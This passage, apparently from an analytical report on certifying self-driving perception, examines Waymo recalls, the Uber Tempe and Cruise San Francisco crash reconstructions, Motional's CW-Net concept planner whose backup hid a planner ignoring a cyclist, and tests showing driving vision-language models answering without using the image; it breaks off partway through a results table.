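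Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but his link leads to the recall report. The wording suggests a perception failure, but it fits at least two different errors. The system could have missed the cones, or it could have detected each cone without concluding that the lane was closed. Waymo raised another possibility in June, that the system recognized a closure but the planner prioritized another hazard.

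The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the cars detected the cones and steered around them, because a car can also pass between widely spaced cones without detecting them.

A perception test could separate these explanations by scoring "cone" and "lane closed" as two concepts. If both were correct and the car still entered the lane, the fault would be in planning. "Lane closed" is harder to label, because the examiner has to decide whether a lane closes at the first warning sign, the first cone or the point where the cones block it completely. Such a test could have shown whether the June update improved recognition. Without it, outsiders know only that the cars continued to enter closed lanes.

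Some closures have no cones or signs. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to pass one of these road blocks, briefly using the shoulder. The system may have detected every police car correctly without recognizing that together they were closing the road.

### Police hand signals

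Waymo filed the second November recall on the same day, 19 November, apparently also for its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It concerns junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it follows a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

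In this case the system seems to have detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, at least at first. The published accounts do not establish what happened next. The system may have lost the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, which would be a fault in how it maintains its description of the scene. Or it may have retained the instruction but treated it as no longer binding, which would be a planning fault.

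An accuracy test that scored each camera frame separately could miss either fault. While a passing bus hides the officer, the frame shows no officer, so the examiner would not count an error. But the concept "an officer has told this car to wait" remains true until the officer waves the car on. To test that concept, the examiner would have to label whole sequences and check that the system retained the instruction while the officer was hidden.

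Behavioural tests need similar care. A tester who recorded only whether the car stopped would have passed both the car that stopped for the officer and the cars that stopped for school buses but left too soon. The test has to continue until the car may legally proceed, and preferably include something that blocks the view. Hogan points out that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. An examiner would therefore have to decide whose signals count before scoring this concept.

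### Estimating the share due to perception

If the descriptions are accurate, perception contributed to at least three of Waymo's eight recalls: those over the pole, the construction zones and the closed lanes. It may also have contributed to the three over gates and chains, school buses and hand signals. Perception therefore contributed to between 38% and 75% of the recalls, and the upper figure assumes that it played no part in the flooding and towed-truck recalls.

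The balance changes when incidents are counted instead of recalls. The gate and school bus recalls account for at least 35 reported incidents, and the three recalls in which Waymo names perception account for at least 25, so most of these incidents have no clearly stated cause. The number of recalls also depends on how a company groups its faults. Waymo combined 16 collisions with gates and chains in one recall but addressed freeway closures in two.

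Vehicle counts are even less useful for this purpose. All the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a single fault can cause all of them to be recalled. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 vehicles to 4,488 mainly because its fleet grew. The eight recalls add up to about 22,000 vehicles, nearly five times the size of the fleet in November 2026, because most cars are counted several times. A larger fleet also drives more miles and encounters rare situations sooner, so four recalls in 2026 do not show that the software got worse.

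NHTSA (2026) lists the construction-zone recall under the component "autonomous/self driving: software", which covers perception, prediction and planning, so NHTSA's categories do not help to identify which of these failed.

Recalls follow visible behaviour, so they could not show how often hidden misperceptions occur even if every manufacturer disclosed every cause. For the question of certification, this is their most serious limit. Recalls probably also understate perception errors relative to planning errors, because the planner or a backup layer can compensate for a wrong description of the scene, while fewer safeguards remain after the planner has chosen a wrong path.

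The recalls suggest some of the concepts a perception test would need to cover. In the pole recall, the system assigned a wrong property to an object it had apparently detected. In the construction-zone and closed-lane recalls, it at least sometimes failed to recognize that a road was closed. A test that checked only whether the system detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians would have missed all of these faults.

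NHTSA could learn more without a new test by requiring manufacturers to complete the cause field. A useful entry would record whether the system detected the object, how it classified it and how the planner used that information. Waymo probably had at least some of these details for the construction zones, since it had set out to find the root causes before returning its cars to the freeway.

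## Two crashes reconstructed from perception records

For two crashes, investigators have published what the system detected, how it classified it and what the planner did with the result. Most recall reports omit these details. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used Uber's data to reconstruct the first crash, which happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The robotaxi company Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the second, which happened in San Francisco in 2023, and released a redacted version of the findings. Neither investigation found a broken sensor or computer, so the errors came from the systems' design.

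### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds, never identified

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A test operator was behind the wheel.

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it then predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a person's path from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

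The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
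| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her to the right |
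| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound and plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 63 km/h. It had slowed slightly beforehand, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The system registered an object at almost twice the 60-metre detection range that UN Regulation No. 157 requires for a top speed of 80 km/h. A tester who accepted any new object as a detection would have passed the system.

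Classification was much worse, because the system never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a bicycle for about 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds, and whether that was an error is debatable, since she was pushing one. But even an examiner who accepted that label would have learned little about the danger, because a bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along it, while a person pushing one may be walking across.

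The predicted path was the most damaging error. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, so it could still have stopped if it had started braking almost immediately. At that moment the system classified her as a "bicycle", which was defensible, but predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

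The software had lost her earlier positions, which would have shown which way she was moving. At 1.5 seconds, it therefore treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking towards.

Other errors came from how the system used its perception results. It had correctly placed her in the car's path by 1.2 seconds before impact, but avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to intervene. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software only sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

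Uber later removed the delay and allowed the braking force to build four times as fast. With those settings, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 37 km/h instead of 63 km/h, assuming the brakes responded at once. This part of the failure was in the planner, but it arose partly from perception, because Uber had added the delay out of fear that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

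The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### What a test could have shown before Tempe

A test of the concept "pedestrian ahead" would have exposed the classification error only if it included people away from crosswalks, preferably some pushing bicycles at night. The NTSB attributes the missing classification partly to the lack of a crosswalk, but it also describes how the system handled pedestrians it had identified away from crosswalks. If location did affect the classification, testing the classifier on cropped pictures of people would have missed the problem.

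The examiner would have had to score whole sequences to catch the loss of the pedestrian's earlier positions, as with Waymo's hand-signal fault, using a concept such as "person crossing towards the car's lane". The system did not represent this until she was already in the lane. A simpler measure would be how often the system reclassifies an object while tracking it. It reclassified her at least seven times in 4.4 seconds.

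Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The company could have labelled those encounters and counted how often the system changed its classification of the person, including in the many cases where the car didn't need to brake. Ordinary driving can reveal hidden misperceptions if someone compares the system's output with the scene.

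After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. The software identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted her path. In the simulation, the car braked in time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because the developers already knew about this case when they changed the software.

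A behavioural test of the same scenario would probably have done at least as well. Uber already used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect people crossing the road, so it could have driven its automated car towards one. After the crash, the British organization Thatcham Research ran almost exactly this test, with a dummy pushing a bicycle in front of the same model of Volvo. The car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own system was driving, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

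Volvo also simulated the crash, and its emergency braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the simulation tested only the braking logic, while the Thatcham test used real sensors and tested perception as well.

A behavioural test would also have exposed the one-second delay and the lack of hard braking, which no measure of concept accuracy could have detected. But the result of such a test depends on details of the scene. If the dummy had no bicycle, the software might have settled on the class "pedestrian", extrapolated the path and stopped the car. A tester who also recorded the classes would have seen any switching between them, even if the car passed.

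### San Francisco: a tracked pedestrian disappears

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 35 km/h, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

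Cruise (2024) published Exponent's technical review as part of a filing with a California regulator. The robotaxi correctly classified and tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds, until the Nissan hit her. About two seconds before that first collision, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a crash between them. But its planner checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. The error was in how the planner used accurate information, so a test of concept accuracy would not have counted it.

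Within a second of the first collision, the system began to classify and track her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan. It last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. By then it had detected that something occupied the space ahead but had not identified what it was. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before contact, and the robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h.

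Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the collision only if it had issued a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was just as the woman landed in the lane. The firm still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left about two seconds to start braking.

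Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the robotaxi had earlier accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane, because its prediction model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. Koopman also advises readers to assume that Cruise's published reports present the company as favourably as possible. Many of the passages about perception are redacted, so outsiders cannot check exactly why the tracking failed.

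### The wrong side of the car

The most serious perception error came at the moment of impact. Cruise's collision software used the latest tracking data to determine where the car had been hit. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had struck her.

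This led the software to use its milder response for side collisions, which was to stop and then pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after contact and moved off again 0.05 seconds later, dragging the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The vehicle stopped again only because the woman's body was holding back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault response. According to Koopman, it could otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

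A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stay. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed there despite recording the wrong type of collision.

The decisive error was in the software's estimate of the pedestrian's location. Exponent concluded that the software's failure to label her consistently as a pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

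Even with that error, a more cautious rule would have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something it presumes to be a person should not move again until a remote operator has checked the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, by which time it was already pulling over. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

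After the crash, Cruise's leaders also failed to tell regulators clearly that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel attributed this failure to poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the resulting recall, Cruise named the collision detection software but entered "NR" as the cause. The later review identified the misplaced track and the map error.

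### Testing what happens after an impact

An ordinary test of pedestrian detection would have missed Cruise's problem. The system tracked the woman correctly for about 36 of the 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, so an examiner scoring the whole encounter would have recorded about 95% accuracy. Nearly all the errors that mattered occurred in the remaining two seconds and after the impact.

The test would have needed concepts such as "contact at the front" and "person under the car". Cruise's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, mentions a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. An examiner could have placed low objects close to the bumper, where the lidar sensors could not detect them properly, and compared the software's record of the contact point with the true one. The examiner would have needed access to an output specific to Cruise's design, much as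 the damage score for utility poles was specific to Waymo's. "Person under the car" is a more general concept, so a regulator could ask any manufacturer how its system determines that someone is there.

A behavioural test could also have exposed the fault, but only if it continued after the collision. Many tests end at the collision because a car that hits the dummy has already failed. The tester would have had to put a dummy low in the lane, let the car hit it and watch whether the car moved again.

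The test result might also have depended on the lane. A car that mistakenly recorded a side collision would probably still have stayed put and passed the test in the outermost lane of a correctly mapped track, but in an inner lane the same mistake would have made it pull over. The recorded contact point would have revealed the error in either lane, so here a perception test has an advantage over a behavioural one.

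Driving on public roads was unlikely to reveal the fault in time. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%.

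Cruise employees defended the failure to track the woman by calling the scenario an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. It was certainly unusual for the Nissan to throw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. But testing for the dragging only required expecting that a robotaxi would one day hit a person and then have to decide whether it was safe to move.

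## A test car that stopped for a cyclist its planner had ignored

Investigators examined the software in Tempe and San Francisco because of crashes, but engineers from Motional and researchers at MIT found a serious error in a car that had hit nobody. On a closed track, their test car stopped for a cyclist on every approach, although its planner kept choosing paths that ignored the cyclist. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described the experiment in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. The final version may have revised the preprint's detailed scores for the planner's concepts.

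### A planner that scores paths by named concepts

The test car's planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which is described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022). The planner generates a varied set of candidate paths, removes some with a simple safety filter, and scores the rest with a trained network. The car then follows the path with the best score.

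Motional trained the scoring network on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from what the experts did to the scores that would explain their choices. In its standard form, it assumes that an expert picks path *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = e^(*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*r*ⱼ)

where *r*ᵢ is the score of path *i* and the sum runs over all the candidates. Training raises the scores of the paths that experts took, compared with the alternatives. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

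The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) replaces the last layer of this scoring network with a concept classifier. The classifier produces values for named concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", which the car's display shows. These values alone determine the score of each candidate path, so CW-Net is a concept bottleneck like the one in the traffic-sign classifier, but inside a planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

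Kenny calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the driving decision has to pass through the concept values. Written explanations don't offer that assurance. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote a model's text, its path barely changed. Even so, causal faithfulness only guarantees that the value labelled "close to cyclist" can influence the car. Somebody still has to check whether that value responds to cyclists by comparing it with the true scene.

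### Good driving with poor concepts

CW-Net's driving scores were within 1% of the original planner's, so adding the concepts barely affected performance. But the concepts were often inaccurate. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues report 54% accuracy, 23% precision and 77% recall. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures are probably averages over all the concepts, since a single concept with that precision and recall would have an F1 score of 0.35. Treating them as one concept still helps to show what they mean. They would fit a set of 1,000 scenes in which the concept was truly present in 164:

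| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | 126 | 422 |
| **Not reported** | 38 | 414 |

More than three-quarters of the reports are false alarms. A classifier that never reported the concept would be useless, yet it would be right in 836 scenes, an accuracy of about 84%. If a regulator required 80% accuracy, that classifier would pass and CW-Net would fail. If the regulator instead allowed a miss rate of up to 25%, CW-Net would pass despite its 422 false alarms.

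An average can also hide poor performance on the concept that matters most. For bicycles, the preprint gives an accuracy of 21%, a recall of 42% and an F1 score that rounds to zero. These three figures are compatible only if cyclists were present in fewer than one in 200 scenes and the classifier reported them in roughly four out of five. Reporting cyclists at random in four out of five scenes would have found about 80% of them, so the classifier did worse than guessing. The recall may be partly chance because the data contain so few cyclists, but these scores give no evidence that the planner could tell when a cyclist was there. The planner would still have passed a test that required an average recall of 75%.

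The bicycle scores are also hard to reconcile with the track test, where the display showed a value below 1% for the cyclist. The team may have set a very low threshold for counting the concept as present, or the classifier may have behaved differently on the track. Either way, an examiner can learn little from an accuracy figure without knowing what value counts as a "yes".

A planner can drive well even when the concepts that control it are wrong almost half the time. This may be because the planner uses the concepts' values to rank paths, whereas the accuracy figure depends on whether each value is above or below a threshold. Suppose "close to cyclist" has a value of 0.9 for a path that passes right beside a cyclist and 0.6 for a path that stops well short. With a threshold of 0.5, the second value is an error. But if a high value lowers a path's score, the planner still ranks the stopping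 path higher.

Information leakage, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues tried to prevent by rounding their concept values to 0 or 1, could also contribute. CW-Net learned the concepts while learning to imitate the original planner, so its concept values may contain information about the scene that is unrelated to their names. That would help the driving but make the names less trustworthy.

The preprint's figures do not support MIT News's description of CW-Net's explanations as accurate. The final version also contains errors in concept classification, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

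A regulator that required a minimum concept accuracy could have excluded a planner that scored poorly on concepts but drove about as well as the one it replaced. But good driving scores do not prove that a planner is safe, because the same type of planner later ignored a cyclist.

### A cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues report three episodes from the track in which the concept display helped explain the car's behaviour to the safety driver. One involved parked vehicles. The other two are more informative about certification because in both the driver had formed a plausible but wrong explanation.

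In the first of these, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior authors, attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's training data.

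A behavioural test would have caught this fault, since a car should not stop on an empty road. The concept helped with the diagnosis, because without it engineers might have worked on how the system recognizes cones. Removing the cone showed that the first explanation was wrong, but not that the second was right, and most of CW-Net's positive reports were false alarms. An examiner could check the second explanation by setting the "stopped vehicle" value to zero and seeing whether the planner still stopped the car.

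The cyclist episode was more serious because the car behaved correctly. It stopped on every approach, and the driver believed it was responding to the cyclist, but the value for the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. According to Tomov, the driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner had no input for that information. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, but rule-based backups overrode them and stopped the car.

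MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", which could suggest that the car had failed to see the cyclist. "The model" here is the planner, and the car's perception module had detected the cyclist. A regulator who mistook this for an ordinary detection failure might require a better perception module.

### What different tests would have found

This car would have passed a test of its perception module alone, at least as far as the cyclist was concerned, because an examiner comparing the module's list of objects with the track would have found the cyclist listed each time. The car would also have passed a behavioural test, because it stopped. An examiner who required both certificates would therefore still have approved a planner that ignored cyclists.

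A test of the concepts inside the planner would have recorded a miss on every approach. The episode is therefore good evidence for looking beyond the perception module, but weaker evidence for requiring a minimum concept accuracy, because simpler methods could have found this fault.

The simplest way to find out that the planner ignored cyclists would have been to read a list of its inputs. The system diagram that EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires would have shown, if it was detailed enough, that no information about cyclists reached the planner. A list of inputs would not reveal a planner that received this information but had learned to disregard it. To detect that, an examiner could delete the cyclist from the list of objects given to the planner and see whether its chosen path changed.

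Another method is to record what the planner proposed as well as what the car did. Motional deployed CW-Net on the car using Lab2Car, software that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) developed for testing experimental planners safely. Lab2Car takes the planner's output as a rough sketch, adds limits based on the map and on other road users' detected positions and predicted movements, and calculates a path the car can follow comfortably within those limits. Kenny and colleagues do not say whether Lab2Car was the layer that stopped the car for the cyclist, but it makes the same kind of correction.

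Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this correction can mask unsafe behaviour. They recommend comparing the planner's sketch with the final path, and replaying the recorded scene in simulation without the correction. In the cyclist episode, the sketch would have continued towards the cyclist, while the final path stopped short. An examiner could have spotted that difference without named concepts or a labelled scene. The comparison would show that the planner was wrong, but not what it had failed to take into account.

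### How much a backup can hide

Heim and colleagues measured the effect of their software, Lab2Car, in 1,602 simulated scenarios, each based on 30 seconds of recorded driving in Las Vegas. They tested it with three planners: Urban Driver, which learned by imitating human drivers; PPO, which learned from rewards in simulation; and IDM, a classical formula for following the car in front. The table compares runs in which the car followed the planner's path regardless of obstacles with runs in which Lab2Car also enforced limits around obstacles.

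| Planner | Front collisions per 100 scenarios, no limits | Front collisions per 100 scenarios, with limits | Acceleration violations per scenario, no limits | Acceleration violations per scenario, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 1.48 |
| IDM | 5.4 | 3.1 | 0.84 | 1.71 |

Without the limits, the three planners had similar collision rates, and Urban Driver's was slightly the highest. Adding the limits made Urban Driver's rate the lowest by a wide margin. Someone who tested only the complete car would have concluded that Urban Driver was by far the safest planner, but most of the difference came from how well it combined with Lab2Car.

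The last two columns suggest that a careful behavioural test could still detect signs of a hidden error. Speeding up or braking too hard became two to three and a half times as common with the limits in place. Heim and colleagues suspected this happened because the software was trying to follow a planner's instruction to accelerate while also braking for an obstacle. In the cyclist episode, according to MIT News, emergency braking began when the car got too close. A tester would have missed this by recording only whether the car stopped, but might have asked why it braked so late after also measuring when and how hard it braked.

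Heim and colleagues saw the same masking with a real car on a private track. When the car was protected only against fixed obstacles on the map, the safety driver had to take over twice in 75 seconds of driving because Urban Driver failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. The car drove for about 17 minutes without a safety-related takeover when it was also protected against other road users.

### Whether a working backup excuses the planner

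Some engineers would say that nothing went wrong when the car stopped for the cyclist. Designers include backups because they expect planners to make mistakes, and this backup prevented a collision every time. These engineers would have regulators judge the whole vehicle and let manufacturers decide which part protects cyclists. The EU regulation allows this.

This argument is convincing for one of Motional's own planners, which uses a classical search method called A* to find a route around parked vehicles and fixed obstacles but ignores everything that moves. Lab2Car makes the car yield to moving road users. Motional drove this combination on public roads for nearly two hours, in the crowded pick-up areas of Las Vegas casinos, with no safety-related takeovers. The car covered only 641 metres, which is modest evidence of safety, but the design is reasonable because the engineers knew that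 the planner ignored pedestrians and moving cars and set up Lab2Car accordingly.

The cyclist episode differs because the driver supervising the car believed the planner was responding to the cyclist. If the people responsible for a vehicle think it has two layers of protection when it has only one, they can misjudge the risk by a large factor.

Suppose the planner and the backup each fail to respond to one crossing cyclist in 1,000, and that these failures are independent. Both would then fail for one cyclist in a million. If the planner ignores cyclists altogether, the car relies on the backup alone and fails for one in 1,000, a thousand times as often. Behavioural tests would be unlikely to reveal the difference. In 30 test crossings, the weaker car would have a 97% chance of passing every time. Testers would need about 3,000 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

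The planner and Lab2Car are also less independent than assumed, because they rely on the same perception and prediction modules. Heim and colleagues note that Lab2Car cannot prevent every collision because the predictions may be wrong. If the perception module misses a cyclist, neither the planner nor the backup can respond. Perception accuracy therefore matters more in a car whose planner ignores cyclists, because the backup has no other way to detect them. A certificate for the perception module would have been useful for Motional's car, even though it would not have revealed the fault in the planner.

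A backup that brakes late also leaves less spare stopping distance for a wet road than a planner that slows down early for the cyclist.

As the objection says, then, a manufacturer may rely on a backup, but only if it counts the backup as the sole protection in its safety case and shows that the backup is good enough alone. A safety case that also counted the planner as protection would have been wrong about this car, and the stops on the track would have seemed to confirm it. Testing with the backups switched off is one way to find out which layer is stopping the car.

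### What the human studies add

The team designed CW-Net to help people predict what a car will do, so its formal experiments measured people's predictions rather than the car's safety. The preprint reports an online study with 120 participants. According to The Rundown, the final version has two online studies. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed responses from the 99 participants who remained after attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Concept explanations improved people's predictions, including for surprising events in the larger study.

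The comparison with speed and steering makes it less likely that people did better simply because they had more information on the screen. It suggests that the concepts carry some information about the planner's behaviour despite their low accuracy. An examiner could use them to choose behavioural tests. A value near zero with a cyclist directly ahead would be a good reason to run many more tests with cyclists, at different speeds and with the backups' interventions recorded.

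The studies do not establish that such explanations prevent crashes. The public-road recordings in the larger study came from a car driven by a person, not the planner. On the track, the driver could respond to a suspicious value by slowing down or taking over. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so the developer would have to find the fault before the car carried passengers. Even trained drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, according to the project page that The Rundown cites.

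The track evidence is also narrow. It comes from a few episodes with one type of planner, which Tomov describes as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". A production planner would almost certainly receive information about cyclists, so the episode cannot show how often cars in service have faults of this kind. Tomov suggests that regulators who want more transparency could eventually require technology like CW-Net. Motional helped develop it and could benefit from such a rule. The preprint's scores for bicycles are also a reason to be careful about what the rule would demand. A manufacturer could comply by adding a layer of named concepts to its planner, even if the names did not match what the layer's values responded to.

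## Driving models that answer correctly without using the image

Motional's test planner had a layer of named concepts that an examiner could compare with the track. An end-to-end model usually has neither such a layer nor a list of objects, so an examiner needs another way to test its perception. If the model accepts text, the examiner can ask it whether a cyclist is ahead. The examiner can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the same thing from the model's internal numbers. With a vision-language-action model (VLA), the examiner can check the reasoning the model writes.

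All of these can mislead. A probe may find information about the cyclist that the model does not use to choose the path, just as Motional's planner ignored a cyclist that the perception module had listed. Written reasoning may not affect the path either. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. One practical reason for this is that writing out long reasoning takes too much time for real-time driving.

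Questions are also unreliable because training a model to drive can impair its ability to answer them. In the tests by Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. The general-purpose model with the same language component scored 70.6%. Yet Alpamayo-1.5 ranked fourth of the 13 models for the accuracy of its predicted paths, with an average error of 1.31 metres over three seconds. Chembu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software could not interpret it, so the low score may partly reflect badly formed answers. A regulator that set a pass mark for such questions might reject a model for answering badly even though it perceives the road well.

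### Two models with the same score

A high score can be just as misleading. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six small, open vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. These models take in images and text and return text, but they do not drive. The test set has 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images from public driving datasets. Most of the questions are about what a driver should do, such as whether to turn on the headlights. A program derived the correct answers from existing labels for weather, traffic lights and objects.

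In the part of the test about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of questions correctly. PaliGemma was about equally good at both kinds of question, with 67.8% right when the answer was "yes" and 65.8% when it was "no". SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" cases right but only 43.8% of the "yes" cases. These percentages imply that "yes" was the correct answer to about 455 questions in every 1,000, which gives the following counts:

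| Per 1,000 questions | PaliGemma | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 308 | 199 |
| Wrong "no" | 147 | 256 |
| Correct "no" | 359 | 468 |
| Wrong "yes" | 186 | 77 |
| **Total correct** | **667** | **667** |

Someone who answered "no" every time, without looking at any image, would score about 55%.

Which model is safer depends on the question. If "yes" means the driver should slow down, SmolVLM misses the need in 56% of cases and PaliGemma in 32%. If the question is whether overtaking is safe, a wrong "yes" is the dangerous error, and PaliGemma makes more than twice as many of these errors as SmolVLM. Both models would meet a pass mark of 65%, and neither problem would show in the result.

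Moondream, the least accurate of the six models, tends to answer "yes". It scored 80.2% on night scenes but 36.6% on clear daytime scenes, where most precautions are unnecessary. All six models did better at night, which Gangisetty and colleagues attribute to learned associations between a type of scene and the expected answer. That explanation fits Moondream better than SmolVLM, which tends to answer "no" and still did better at night. The models may instead have done better at night because darkness is easy to recognize.

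Most models also did poorly on negated versions of the questions, such as whether headlights were *not* required. Five of the six scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, and only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better than chance, at 73.4%. Rewording a question without changing its meaning had much less effect. No vehicle has to answer negated questions in traffic, so this is not a driving fault in itself. But an examiner would be treating the answers as measurements of what the model perceives, so their accuracy should not depend on the grammar of the question.

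The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answer. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options over several rounds and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 66.1%.

### Black images and artificial fog

Replacing the image with a blank one directly tests whether a model uses it. When Gangisetty and colleagues did this, the models sometimes refused to answer but often still gave confident driving advice. Their explanations tended to rely on general safety rules or on details that were not in the image.

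*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in an older generation of models. Its perception questions asked how a particular object was moving and offered three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct with camera images | Correct with black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
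| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
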